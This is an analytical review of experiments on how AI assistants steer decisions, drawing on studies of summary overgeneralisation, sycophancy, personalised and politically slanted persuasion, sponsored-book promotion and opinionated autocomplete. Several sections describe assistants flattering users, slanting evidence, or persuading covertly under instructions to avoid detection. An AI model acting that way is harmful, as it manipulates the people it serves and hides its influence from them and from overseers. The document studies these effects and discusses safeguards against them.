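Retrieval mistakes are the hardest for the panel member to catch. A page of search results shows her the titles she doesn't open, but an assistant's answer usually lists only the sources it used. The evidence on this stage is mostly indirect. The search-ranking experiments described earlier suggest that people's opinions shift toward the views they read, and tests of older language models found that the models often missed an answer in the middle of a long set of documents. Neither group of studies measured how often a current assistant retrieves a one-sided set of sources.

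Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured the summarising stage more directly. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. It counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number ("patients benefit" instead of "75% of patients benefited"), used the present tense for a past result, or turned a finding into a recommendation. A hiring summary can generalise in the same way. If a referee writes that a candidate's team met its targets in two years out of three, and the summary reports that her teams meet their targets, this small change in wording leaves out the year the team missed them.

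Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 originally contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did, depending on the request.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of these four models. For a set of full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts had written for a medical journal's digest. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their text is, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but users of ordinary chat windows generally can't change the setting.

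This standard is strict. A doctor who reads that a drug "reduces" pain, when the abstract used "reduced", may prescribe the same way regardless, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not test what readers did. They collected their last summaries in March 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. But dropping qualifiers makes a finding look more conclusive than it was, which favors whichever option the finding supports.

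### An assistant that agrees with the user

Language models tend to be sycophantic: they flatter users and support what users already seem to believe. Many researchers worry that this will push people further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decision tasks. The tasks included choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, dividing money between savings and an investment fund, estimating a tax bill, and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

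Each participant did ten tasks, and for each one they read the problem and reported which way they were leaning, for example toward sending little or sending a lot. In about a third of cases they then decided alone. In the rest, they first chatted for two and a half to four minutes with an assistant based on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and the suggested opening message included their leaning. Half of these chats used a prompt meant to imitate an ordinary consumer chatbot. The other half added an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

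To measure the slant, the researchers listed 201 considerations across the tasks and had another language model mark which ones the assistant raised. They checked a sample of that model's ratings against those of human assistants. They then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, measuring the difference in standard deviations (the typical spread of answers to the same task).

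| | No assistant | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of raising an argument if it supported the user's leaning | – | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant took the user's side, yet it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned toward high answers and people who had leaned toward low ones. The first group lowered their answers and the second raised theirs, which shrank the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the effect was statistically distinguishable from zero in only about ten. The only task with even marginal evidence of a wider gap was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

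The gap was about the same with the more sycophantic assistant as with no assistant. Sycophancy therefore widened the gap, but even at this level it only cancelled the convergence that the ordinary assistant produced. Users rated the more sycophantic assistant as slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic, but 82% wrongly predicted that it would make people's choices diverge. Only six predicted both that the ordinary assistant would make choices converge and that sycophancy would work against this. The survey used a slightly different measure for three yes-or-no tasks, and on that measure the convergence was smaller, at 0.13 standard deviations.

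### Why slanted advice brought choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the useful information in the assistant's replies outweighed their slant. Someone who leans toward A has probably thought of more reasons for A than for B, so reasons for B are more likely to be new to her.

Suppose the panel member has thought of three points for A and none for B. An assistant raises three points for A and two for B. If she had already thought of all three points for A, she now has three for A and two for B, so A's lead shrinks from three to one even though most of what she read favoured A. A more sycophantic assistant raises four points for A, one of them new to her, and one for B. She then has four for A and one for B, so A's lead is three, the same as before she asked.

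Other results support this account. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Random answers would also have narrowed the gap between the two groups, but would not have made people more accurate. Extra time to think can't be the main cause either, because the more sycophantic chats had the same time limits and barely narrowed the gap.

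No group talked to a neutral assistant, so the experiment compares slanted advice with no advice. Balanced advice might have been better than both. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional, lowering the share from 62% to 50% would narrow the gap by about another 0.14. For many of the tasks, it is unclear whether a narrower gap would mean better decisions, because there is no agreed right answer to questions such as how much of $3 a person should give away.

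The more sycophantic assistant made people surer of their choices than the ordinary one did, but it seems to have reduced their errors by less. The tasks had little to do with anyone's identity or pride, and Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may do more harm in politics or personal quarrels. They cite an experiment in which a sycophantic assistant left people less willing to repair a conflict than an assistant designed to be the opposite did.

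### Fitting an argument to one person

An assistant can also keep its facts and recommendation the same but present them differently to each user. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested this with 240 people who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, using real market data and an argument for and an argument against each one. They then discussed their ranking with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again.

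The researchers assigned the assistant one of the six possible rankings regardless of what the participant thought. It argued for that ranking in the same six steps every time and had instructions to use only the facts already on the screen. For half the participants, it also had to connect every reply to something about them, such as their job, age, household or income.

Of the participants who received these personalised arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. On average, their rankings moved 1.5 points closer to the assistant's on a distance scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.0 for the others. Matching the assistant's conversational style to the participant's personality, which the researchers tested separately, had no clear effect.

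Participants noticed the personalisation, rating how tailored the advice seemed to them at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.4 in the other group. They also reported feeling more influenced. They still shifted their positions, although they did not rate the assistant as more correct or trustworthy.

It can be sensible to give a personalised argument more weight. Someone close to retirement has more reason to care about risk than a 25-year-old, so advice that mentions her age may be more useful to her. But the assistant in this experiment would have used her age to support whichever of the six rankings it had been assigned, so a convincing link between her life and the ranking was no evidence that the ranking suited her.

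The participants were not investing their own money. Personalisation changed how they ranked the investments more than how likely they said they were to invest. They rated that likelihood for each investment on a scale from 0 to 100, and after the chat the assistant's top pick had gained about 27 points relative to its bottom pick. This gain was almost the same with and without personalised arguments. Personalisation may have helped participants rank investments they found about equally attractive, without making them more willing to invest.

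### Wording and emphasis

The way an assistant words a fact can change how much weight a person gives it. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answers.

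Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 answers. The models' answers were right in 65% of cases, so participants would have done even better by copying them. On average across the models, 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong. One participant had correctly judged that a patient who heard well needed no treatment for earwax, then wavered because the analysis stressed that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. In 19 cases, people switched to a wrong answer even though the model's answer was correct, so something in the analysis other than its conclusion may have misled them.

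This result is suggestive, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because nobody read the same facts worded two ways. Some people might also have changed a correct answer on a second look without reading anything. The most common pattern in participants' explanations for their changes was deferring to the AI as a reliable or expert source, which appeared in 59% of the explanations the researchers classified. That is closer to ordinary automation bias than to an effect of wording.

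Cheng and colleagues held the facts fixed in a simulation. Each of the eight models wrote up the same pool of medical claims, and another language model answered questions from these write-ups in two roles, one instructed to reason from probabilities and the other to imitate common human biases. The two roles gave different answers on 1.1% of questions with GPT-5.1's text, but on as many as 16% with a small model's. With the larger models' text, the two roles were almost equally accurate. Because the researchers built the biases into one of the roles, these figures don't measure how often wording misleads real doctors.

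### Assistants with a political slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and, without telling them, assigned each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the assistant, and could then revise it.

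| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative assistant | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal assistant | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The numbers are percentages of the budget. Each group moved about 8% of the money against its own party's usual priorities after a conversation that typically lasted only a few messages. Some of this shift may have come simply from discussing the budget, since only two of the four changes in each group differed clearly from the changes made with the neutral assistant.

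The slanted assistants used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but stressed different aspects of the decision. The conservative assistant wrote more about safety and security, for example, and the liberal one more about equality. Selection was not the only influence, however, because 48% of participants asked the assistant for its opinion on the budget, and many probably received a recommendation.

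In the other task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. Compared with participants who had the neutral assistant, Democrats who talked to the conservative assistant became more favourable to conservative topics, and Republicans who talked to the liberal assistant became less favourable to them.

### Which kind of slant is stronger

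People seem to change their minds more when an assistant disagrees with them, even though they like it less. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Eder, Lechner and Jakesch had 1,000 people discuss a topic such as space exploration with an assistant that argued for or against it. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive, but these assistants changed opinions the least, according to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the results.

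*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a group-level simulation study, also reports larger changes when a language model disagrees. It suggests this is because people who already hold a strong view have little room to move further in the same direction. The stock-ranking experiment fits this explanation. Participants who started further from the assistant's ranking moved further toward it, but the share of the distance they covered did not depend on where they started.

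On present evidence, an assistant with a fixed slant changes decisions more than one that agrees with the user. Fisher's assistants moved people against their own party's priorities, while Conlon and Schwardmann's did not push people further in the direction they already leaned, even with extra instructions to encourage them. Agreement can still have an effect when opinions are unsettled. Democrats who talked to Fisher's liberal assistant became less favourable to conservative topics than those who used the neutral one.

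None of these experiments compared the two kinds of slant on the same task with the same model, and the slants differed in strength as well as direction. Fisher's assistant was instructed to take a political side, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant still devoted 38% of its arguments to the other side. An assistant that never mentioned the other side might have moved people's opinions further apart.

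Measuring how far people change their views also understates the harm an assistant can do by slanting evidence toward what the user already believes. If a panel member wrongly favours A, and a balanced assistant would have changed her mind, an assistant that agrees with her leaves her mistake uncorrected. She makes the same choice, perhaps more confidently, and a researcher who measured only whether her choice changed would record no effect.

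A fixed slant and a slant that follows each user's leaning also affect groups differently. Suppose 100 people use an assistant, with 50 leaning toward finalist A and 50 toward finalist B. If a fixed slant toward A changes the minds of ten people who leaned toward B, the vote goes from 50–50 to 60–40. A slant that follows each user's leaning may make both halves more stubborn, but it gives neither finalist an advantage.

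A tester can't tell from one conversation whether an assistant always favours A or favours whichever side the user leans toward, because both kinds of assistant would give a user who leans toward A mostly arguments for A. The tester has to ask the same question twice, with opposite leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann did this by sending 60 standard opening messages to 54 language models. All 54 gave more arguments for whichever side the message favoured.

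## Whether people notice that a decision was steered

A tester can expose an assistant's slant by asking the same question twice with opposite leanings, but a panel member choosing between finalists sees only her own conversation. Suppose her assistant stressed finalist A's strengths, she voted for A, and she later tells a colleague that the assistant didn't influence her. She may have noticed no slant, or noticed one and believe she allowed for it. She may also be right, because she might have voted for A anyway.

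### Four questions about awareness

Researchers who ask whether people "were aware" of steering often merge four questions.

| Question | Usual measure | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Did she notice a slant? | Ask whether the advice seemed biased | She may say yes without having noticed anything, or notice something and not call it bias |
| Did she identify its direction? | Ask which option the adviser favoured | She may guess correctly |
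| Does she admit that it affected her choice? | Ask her directly, or see whether she mentions the adviser when giving her reasons | She can't observe what she would have chosen without it |
| Did she resist it? | Randomly assign people to different slants, or to none, and compare their choices | The comparison shows an average for the group, not what happened to her |

Researchers can correct for guessing if they count the wrong answers too. Suppose 100 panel members used an assistant that favoured A, and 30 of them noticed. If the other 70 guess, about 35 will say A and 35 will say B, so about 65 people will correctly name A. The 35 wrong answers suggest that about 35 of the right ones were also guesses, which leaves about 30 people who noticed.

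The effect of a question's wording is harder to correct for. Asking people directly about bias will lead some to agree that there must have been some. Asking only whether anything bothered them will miss those who noticed a slant and didn't mind it, which was a weakness of the search-ranking experiments described earlier.

When few people say that an assistant influenced their decision, the reason may be that it influenced few of them, not that the others failed to notice. If an assistant changes ten votes in 100, 90 people can truthfully say that it made no difference to theirs. To show that people don't notice an influence, researchers have to show that it changed the decisions of those who deny it about as much as the decisions of those who admit it.

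People can also notice an influence without resisting it. In the stock-ranking experiment, participants could tell that the assistant was personalising its arguments but still moved toward its ranking. Shoppers who read AI summaries of product reviews showed the third kind of failure. They often rated the summary less helpful than the reviews, even when the summary had changed their opinion more.

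### Choosing a book from a catalogue with hidden sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured noticing, direction and resistance in the same participants. The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed titles as sponsored.

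Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. The rest talked to an AI assistant that showed them five books at a time, usually with the sponsored one first. In one condition, the assistant did nothing else to promote the sponsored book and showed only the catalogue's descriptions. In a second, it was told to persuade people strongly to choose the sponsored book without revealing this. In a third, it used the same persuasion, but people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and every promoted book had a "Sponsored" label. In the last, it was told to persuade people subtly enough that nobody would notice.

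| | Chose a sponsored title | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection accuracy, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Assistant, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Assistant, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Assistant, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

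People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored title 20% of the time, so persuasion accounts for about 41 of the 61 points in the third row. The search page had little or no effect on choices, so the 2.9% in the first row is less alarming than it looks. The assistants ran on five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between them.

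Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books that the system had seemed to favour from a list of everything it had shown them. Their detection score was the share of those picks that were sponsored, and those who said no scored zero. The last column shows the average score, not a count of people. With the persuading assistant, somewhere between 18% and 22% of participants correctly picked at least one sponsored title.

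About 12% of people using the search page, the baseline for guessing, said they had noticed bias, but their picks were hardly better than random. With the concealed assistant, 14.6% reported bias, which is not significantly more. But their picks were right 68% of the time, so many of them had noticed real bias. If people who truly noticed scored 100% and guessers scored 20%, about 9% of all participants detected the concealed persuasion and about 17% detected the unconcealed persuasion.

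Wording probably matters most for the group with labels. Sixty per cent of them said they had noticed no bias, although they had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that labelled advertising isn't bias. Either way, 35.1% is a poor estimate of how many people knew that the assistant was promoting certain books.

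Unlike reports of bias, people's choices don't depend on how they understood the word "bias". Labels and a warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored title by 5.7 points, but this could be chance, since the researchers' interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The people who noticed may still have resisted quite well and been too few to lower the total much. The labels raised the share who reported bias by only 17.6 points. If all of those extra people had gone from a 61% chance of choosing a sponsored title to a 20% chance, the total would have fallen by about 7 points, close to the observed fall.

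Concealment cut the assistant's effect above chance by about half, from 41 points to 21, partly because the assistant gave up techniques that people might have spotted. With concealment, it wrote only 29 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, down from 67. It also made fewer personal appeals and described the competing books more fully.

People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant added caveats to the unsponsored ones or described them flatly. Praise for the sponsored book was a weaker predictor. The study did not control when the models used each technique, so the pattern may not be causal. If it is, it helps explain why few people noticed the steering, because someone wary of a sales pitch will examine the book the assistant praises and may not wonder why the other four sound dull.

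### After participants learned the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. About a third kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| | Kept the book before | Change after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
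| Assistant, placement only | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant, persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Assistant, persuasion with labels | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Assistant, concealed persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

In the condition with unconcealed persuasion and no labels, about 152 people had kept their book. After the explanation, 26 of them switched to the dollar, and five people switched from the dollar to the book. Most people stood by their choice, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the assistants had really convinced them.

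The drop was just as large among people who had seen labels all along. Many of them apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not understood from the labels. Some participants in every group may also have given up a book they still wanted because they were annoyed at the deception.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences doesn't appear to be advising them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

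People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the position it promoted. Laziness explains some of this, since those who finished quickly followed the assistant most. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post favored its position noticeably more than unaided writers did.

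Their opinions also moved, though less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The two assistants shifted attitudes by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, both small effects. Participants might have been trying to please the researchers, but only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

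| | Assistant agreed with the participant | Assistant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

People noticed a slant more often when it went against them, but acknowledged an influence more often when it favored them. A researcher who had asked only one of these questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who was more aware.

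Both questions are loosely worded, since a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, and an assistant can inspire an argument without changing anyone's mind. The division into columns is also imperfect, because Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their initial beliefs only at the end, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the assistant's opinion and of its influence. More than half of the people it disagreed with still called it balanced, which is good evidence that they often missed its opinion. The evidence that they missed its influence is weaker. A rise from 35% to 45% could occur if only ten people in 100 changed their answer, and more than ten in 100 acknowledged an influence, so many of the rest may have been right to deny it. The survey can't show whether the people who admitted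 an influence were the ones who had changed their minds.

### Warnings about the assistant

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Mor Naaman from Jakesch's team, extended this work to more divisive subjects, such as standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered their paper in March 2026, reports that about 2,500 people wrote on such topics. The researchers gave the assistant a left-wing slant on some topics and a right-wing slant on others, and opinions moved toward the assistant's view in both cases.

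PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reported that participants' views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among people who read the suggestions but accepted none of them. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing had more effect than similar points in a fixed block of text, so what people read explains only part of the shift. Most participants still described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced, according to The Transmitter.

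The researchers also told some participants, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift (Naaman, quoted in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*), though the study may have missed a small benefit. Salvi's labels, tested with a different task and much newer models, didn't produce a clear reduction either, so it would be unwise to rely on a general warning.

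One reason to expect this is that a panel member who learns that her assistant is biased still doesn't know what a fair one would have written, so she can't work out how far to correct her view. If the warning comes afterwards, she also has arguments of her own by then, and a point about candidate A isn't false just because a biased assistant suggested it first.

Biased assistants don't always pass their bias on to users. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a paper on gender bias in students' writing, describes earlier findings on bias in shared writing as mixed. One of its examples, a German experiment from 2023, found no bias in what students wrote, but the suggestions they received had no significant bias to pass on.

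### Experts who left the agent out of their reasons

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether specialists keep track of where their ideas come from. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each analysed a data set with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to expand or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

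Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance, so reversing the coin flip changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. The agent's push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. But the analytical choices also influenced that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer.

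Afterwards, participants could usually recall what they had decided, and over half credited the recommendation more to themselves than to the agent. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reported this as only a small fraction of participants acknowledging that the agent had played a role. That goes beyond the evidence, because leaving the agent out of a justification isn't the same as denying its influence. A statistician asked why she adjusted for age will give a statistical reason, even if she remembers that a colleague suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues are more careful, and leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

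The finding still matters for oversight. A manager who read those justifications would see 50 experts giving competent reasons for their choices, and she could not tell from most of their answers that a coin flip had settled much of the analysis.

### Why people's own explanations are weak evidence

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In their view, people explain a choice by inferring a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and sincerely report it as the real one.

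In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers suggested that position had affected it, nearly all of them denied this.

In another study, students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at the answer to a later question. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. These pairs roughly doubled the frequency of the matching answers, from 10% to 20%. Students rarely mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as that Tide is the best-known brand.

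Critics replied that some of these denials may have been correct. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that such an influence shows up only when a researcher compares groups, which no participant can do. If hints raise the share of people who give an answer from 10% to 20%, half of those who gave it would have done so anyway, and they are right to say that the hint made no difference. Ben Newell and David Shanks later argued that shoppers may have looked from left to right and, finding no difference, settled on the last pair. In that case, position affected the choice only by setting the order in which they looked, and a shopper who denied choosing a pair because it was on the right was correct.

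Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon raised a different objection in 1980, arguing that people can report accurately on what they are attending to if they speak while doing the task. Asking people afterwards why they acted as they did is the least reliable method, but it is the usual one in experiments on steering and in committee minutes.

In a later experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing groups because they knew what each person had chosen. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked each person why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

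Participants spotted about 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. When asked, 84% of the people who had missed every swap said they would notice one in such an experiment.

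The stakes were low, and a person may forget a stranger's face within seconds. Some participants may also have trusted the card in their hand over their own memory, or found it awkward to object. The same researchers partly addressed these objections with a supermarket experiment on jam and tea, where shoppers caught no more than about a third of the swaps, but the stakes were low there too. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found that people detected 80% of swaps if an interviewer had first helped them recall in detail how they had made the choice.

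Choice blindness also differs from steering, because a steered person really did make the choice. The experiment shows only that people can give sincere, fluent reasons that cannot be the real ones. Pilots did something similar when they remembered warning signs that had never appeared. How convincingly a panel member explains her decision is therefore little evidence of whether her assistant influenced her. Random assignment is a better test, but it can only show whether assistants influenced a group, not whether one influenced a particular member.

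### Whether a person who stands by her choice was harmed

One could argue that steering doesn't matter if people are happy with what they chose, and the book experiment gives this argument some support. The sponsored titles were chosen at random from books that matched the participant's request, so they were probably about as good as the rest. Participants who had faced persuasion were about as confident as the others that their book suited them, and most who had kept it stuck with it after learning the truth.

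But the researchers never offered participants the other books again. Participants could only keep the book they had or take a dollar, and the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40. If a reader would get $6 worth of enjoyment from the sponsored book and $9 worth from another, the assistant has left her $3 worse off, but she will still keep the sponsored book rather than take the dollar, both before and after she learns the truth. Most participants also took the dollar the first time, so their later choices are weak evidence of whether they regretted the book. A better test would give people neutral descriptions of all five books and let them choose again.

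A random sponsor is also the mildest case, because in a real shop companies pay for promotion, and those with the largest profit margins can afford to pay the most. An assistant that promotes their products will tend to push people toward worse value, and buyers who never see a fair comparison may be just as satisfied.

People in the choice blindness experiment defended photographs they had rejected moments earlier, so endorsing an outcome doesn't show that it matches what a person wanted. People also can't judge a loss they never saw. For example, a hiring manager whose assistant left out a finalist's best work sample can't judge what she missed.

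The reply fails for a hiring panel even if its members are content, because their decision also affects other people. If the assistant steered them away from the better finalist, she does not get the job, and the staff and clients get a worse appointee.

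## Ways to reduce over-reliance and selective influence

If members of a hiring panel can't tell when software has influenced them, they need safeguards that work without their noticing. The panel can change when members see the advice, what information comes with it, or how the program selects evidence. Most of these changes take extra time, and some make people reject good advice as well as bad.

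### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts a quick judgment to make a person think. For example, a panel member might have to record her own score for an applicant before the program shows its recommendation. If the two differ, she has a reason to reopen the file. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

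In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the three test conditions, people made a decision before seeing the advice and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. In other conditions, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately, or there was no AI.

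| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, but it made no difference to accuracy over all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would improve accuracy only when the adviser was right less than about 79% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about three points. The five-point loss in this calculation is uncertain, but other research is consistent with it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and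 colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies as finding that such delays can reduce acceptance of AI advice whether or not it is correct.

The three forcing techniques did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do worse with the systems they liked more, so companies that sell such systems have little reason to include forcing. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding thought.

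Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and listed cognitive forcing among the methods that helped. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric judgments of violence risk. Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies used lay people, so the evidence for the method comes largely from people without professional expertise in the task. Twenty of the 22 also had participants decide before seeing the advice, so the over-reliance they measured occurred in people who had already received this remedy.

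Making a judgment before seeing advice doesn't by itself help someone tell good advice from bad. The pathology experts described earlier had made an estimate for every image two weeks before they saw the AI's predictions. Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts still moved about halfway toward the prediction, whether this improved or worsened their estimate. The experts may have forgotten their first estimates, so comparing the prediction with an estimate they had just made might work better.

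When committee members record their first judgments, they also preserve the independent votes that would be lost if they copied an adviser. Recording takes only a few minutes per applicant once members have read the file.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation could help a panel member notice that a recommendation rests on a mistake, or it could just make the recommendation more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

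Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Across five studies with 731 participants, according to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Much of their evidence came from mazes, where checking a route the AI has drawn can be much quicker than solving a difficult maze.

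A hiring program could explain a recommendation with "strong leadership experience", which a panel member can check only by reading the whole file. She could check "managed twelve people from 2019 to 2022, reference letter, page 3" in half a minute. Before release, designers can time people doing both tasks to see whether checking an explanation is faster than doing the work unaided.

Explanations that are easy to check protect against false statements much better than against omissions, because checking one covers only the reasons it includes. For example, a program may cite page 3 of a candidate's file, where a reader can confirm that the candidate managed twelve people, but not page 9, which records that half of them asked to transfer.

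### A prompt that shows when to be careful

Confidence signals are meant to help a panel member who can't check everything see which recommendations are most likely to be wrong, but early results were disappointing. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference, and Raees and Papangelis listed showing uncertainty among the methods that had no effect.

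A trial that Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026 had a more encouraging result. Seventy-two physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using language models, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The design partly repeats the team's earlier trial, but this time all the physicians faced the errors, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to see a two-part prompt.

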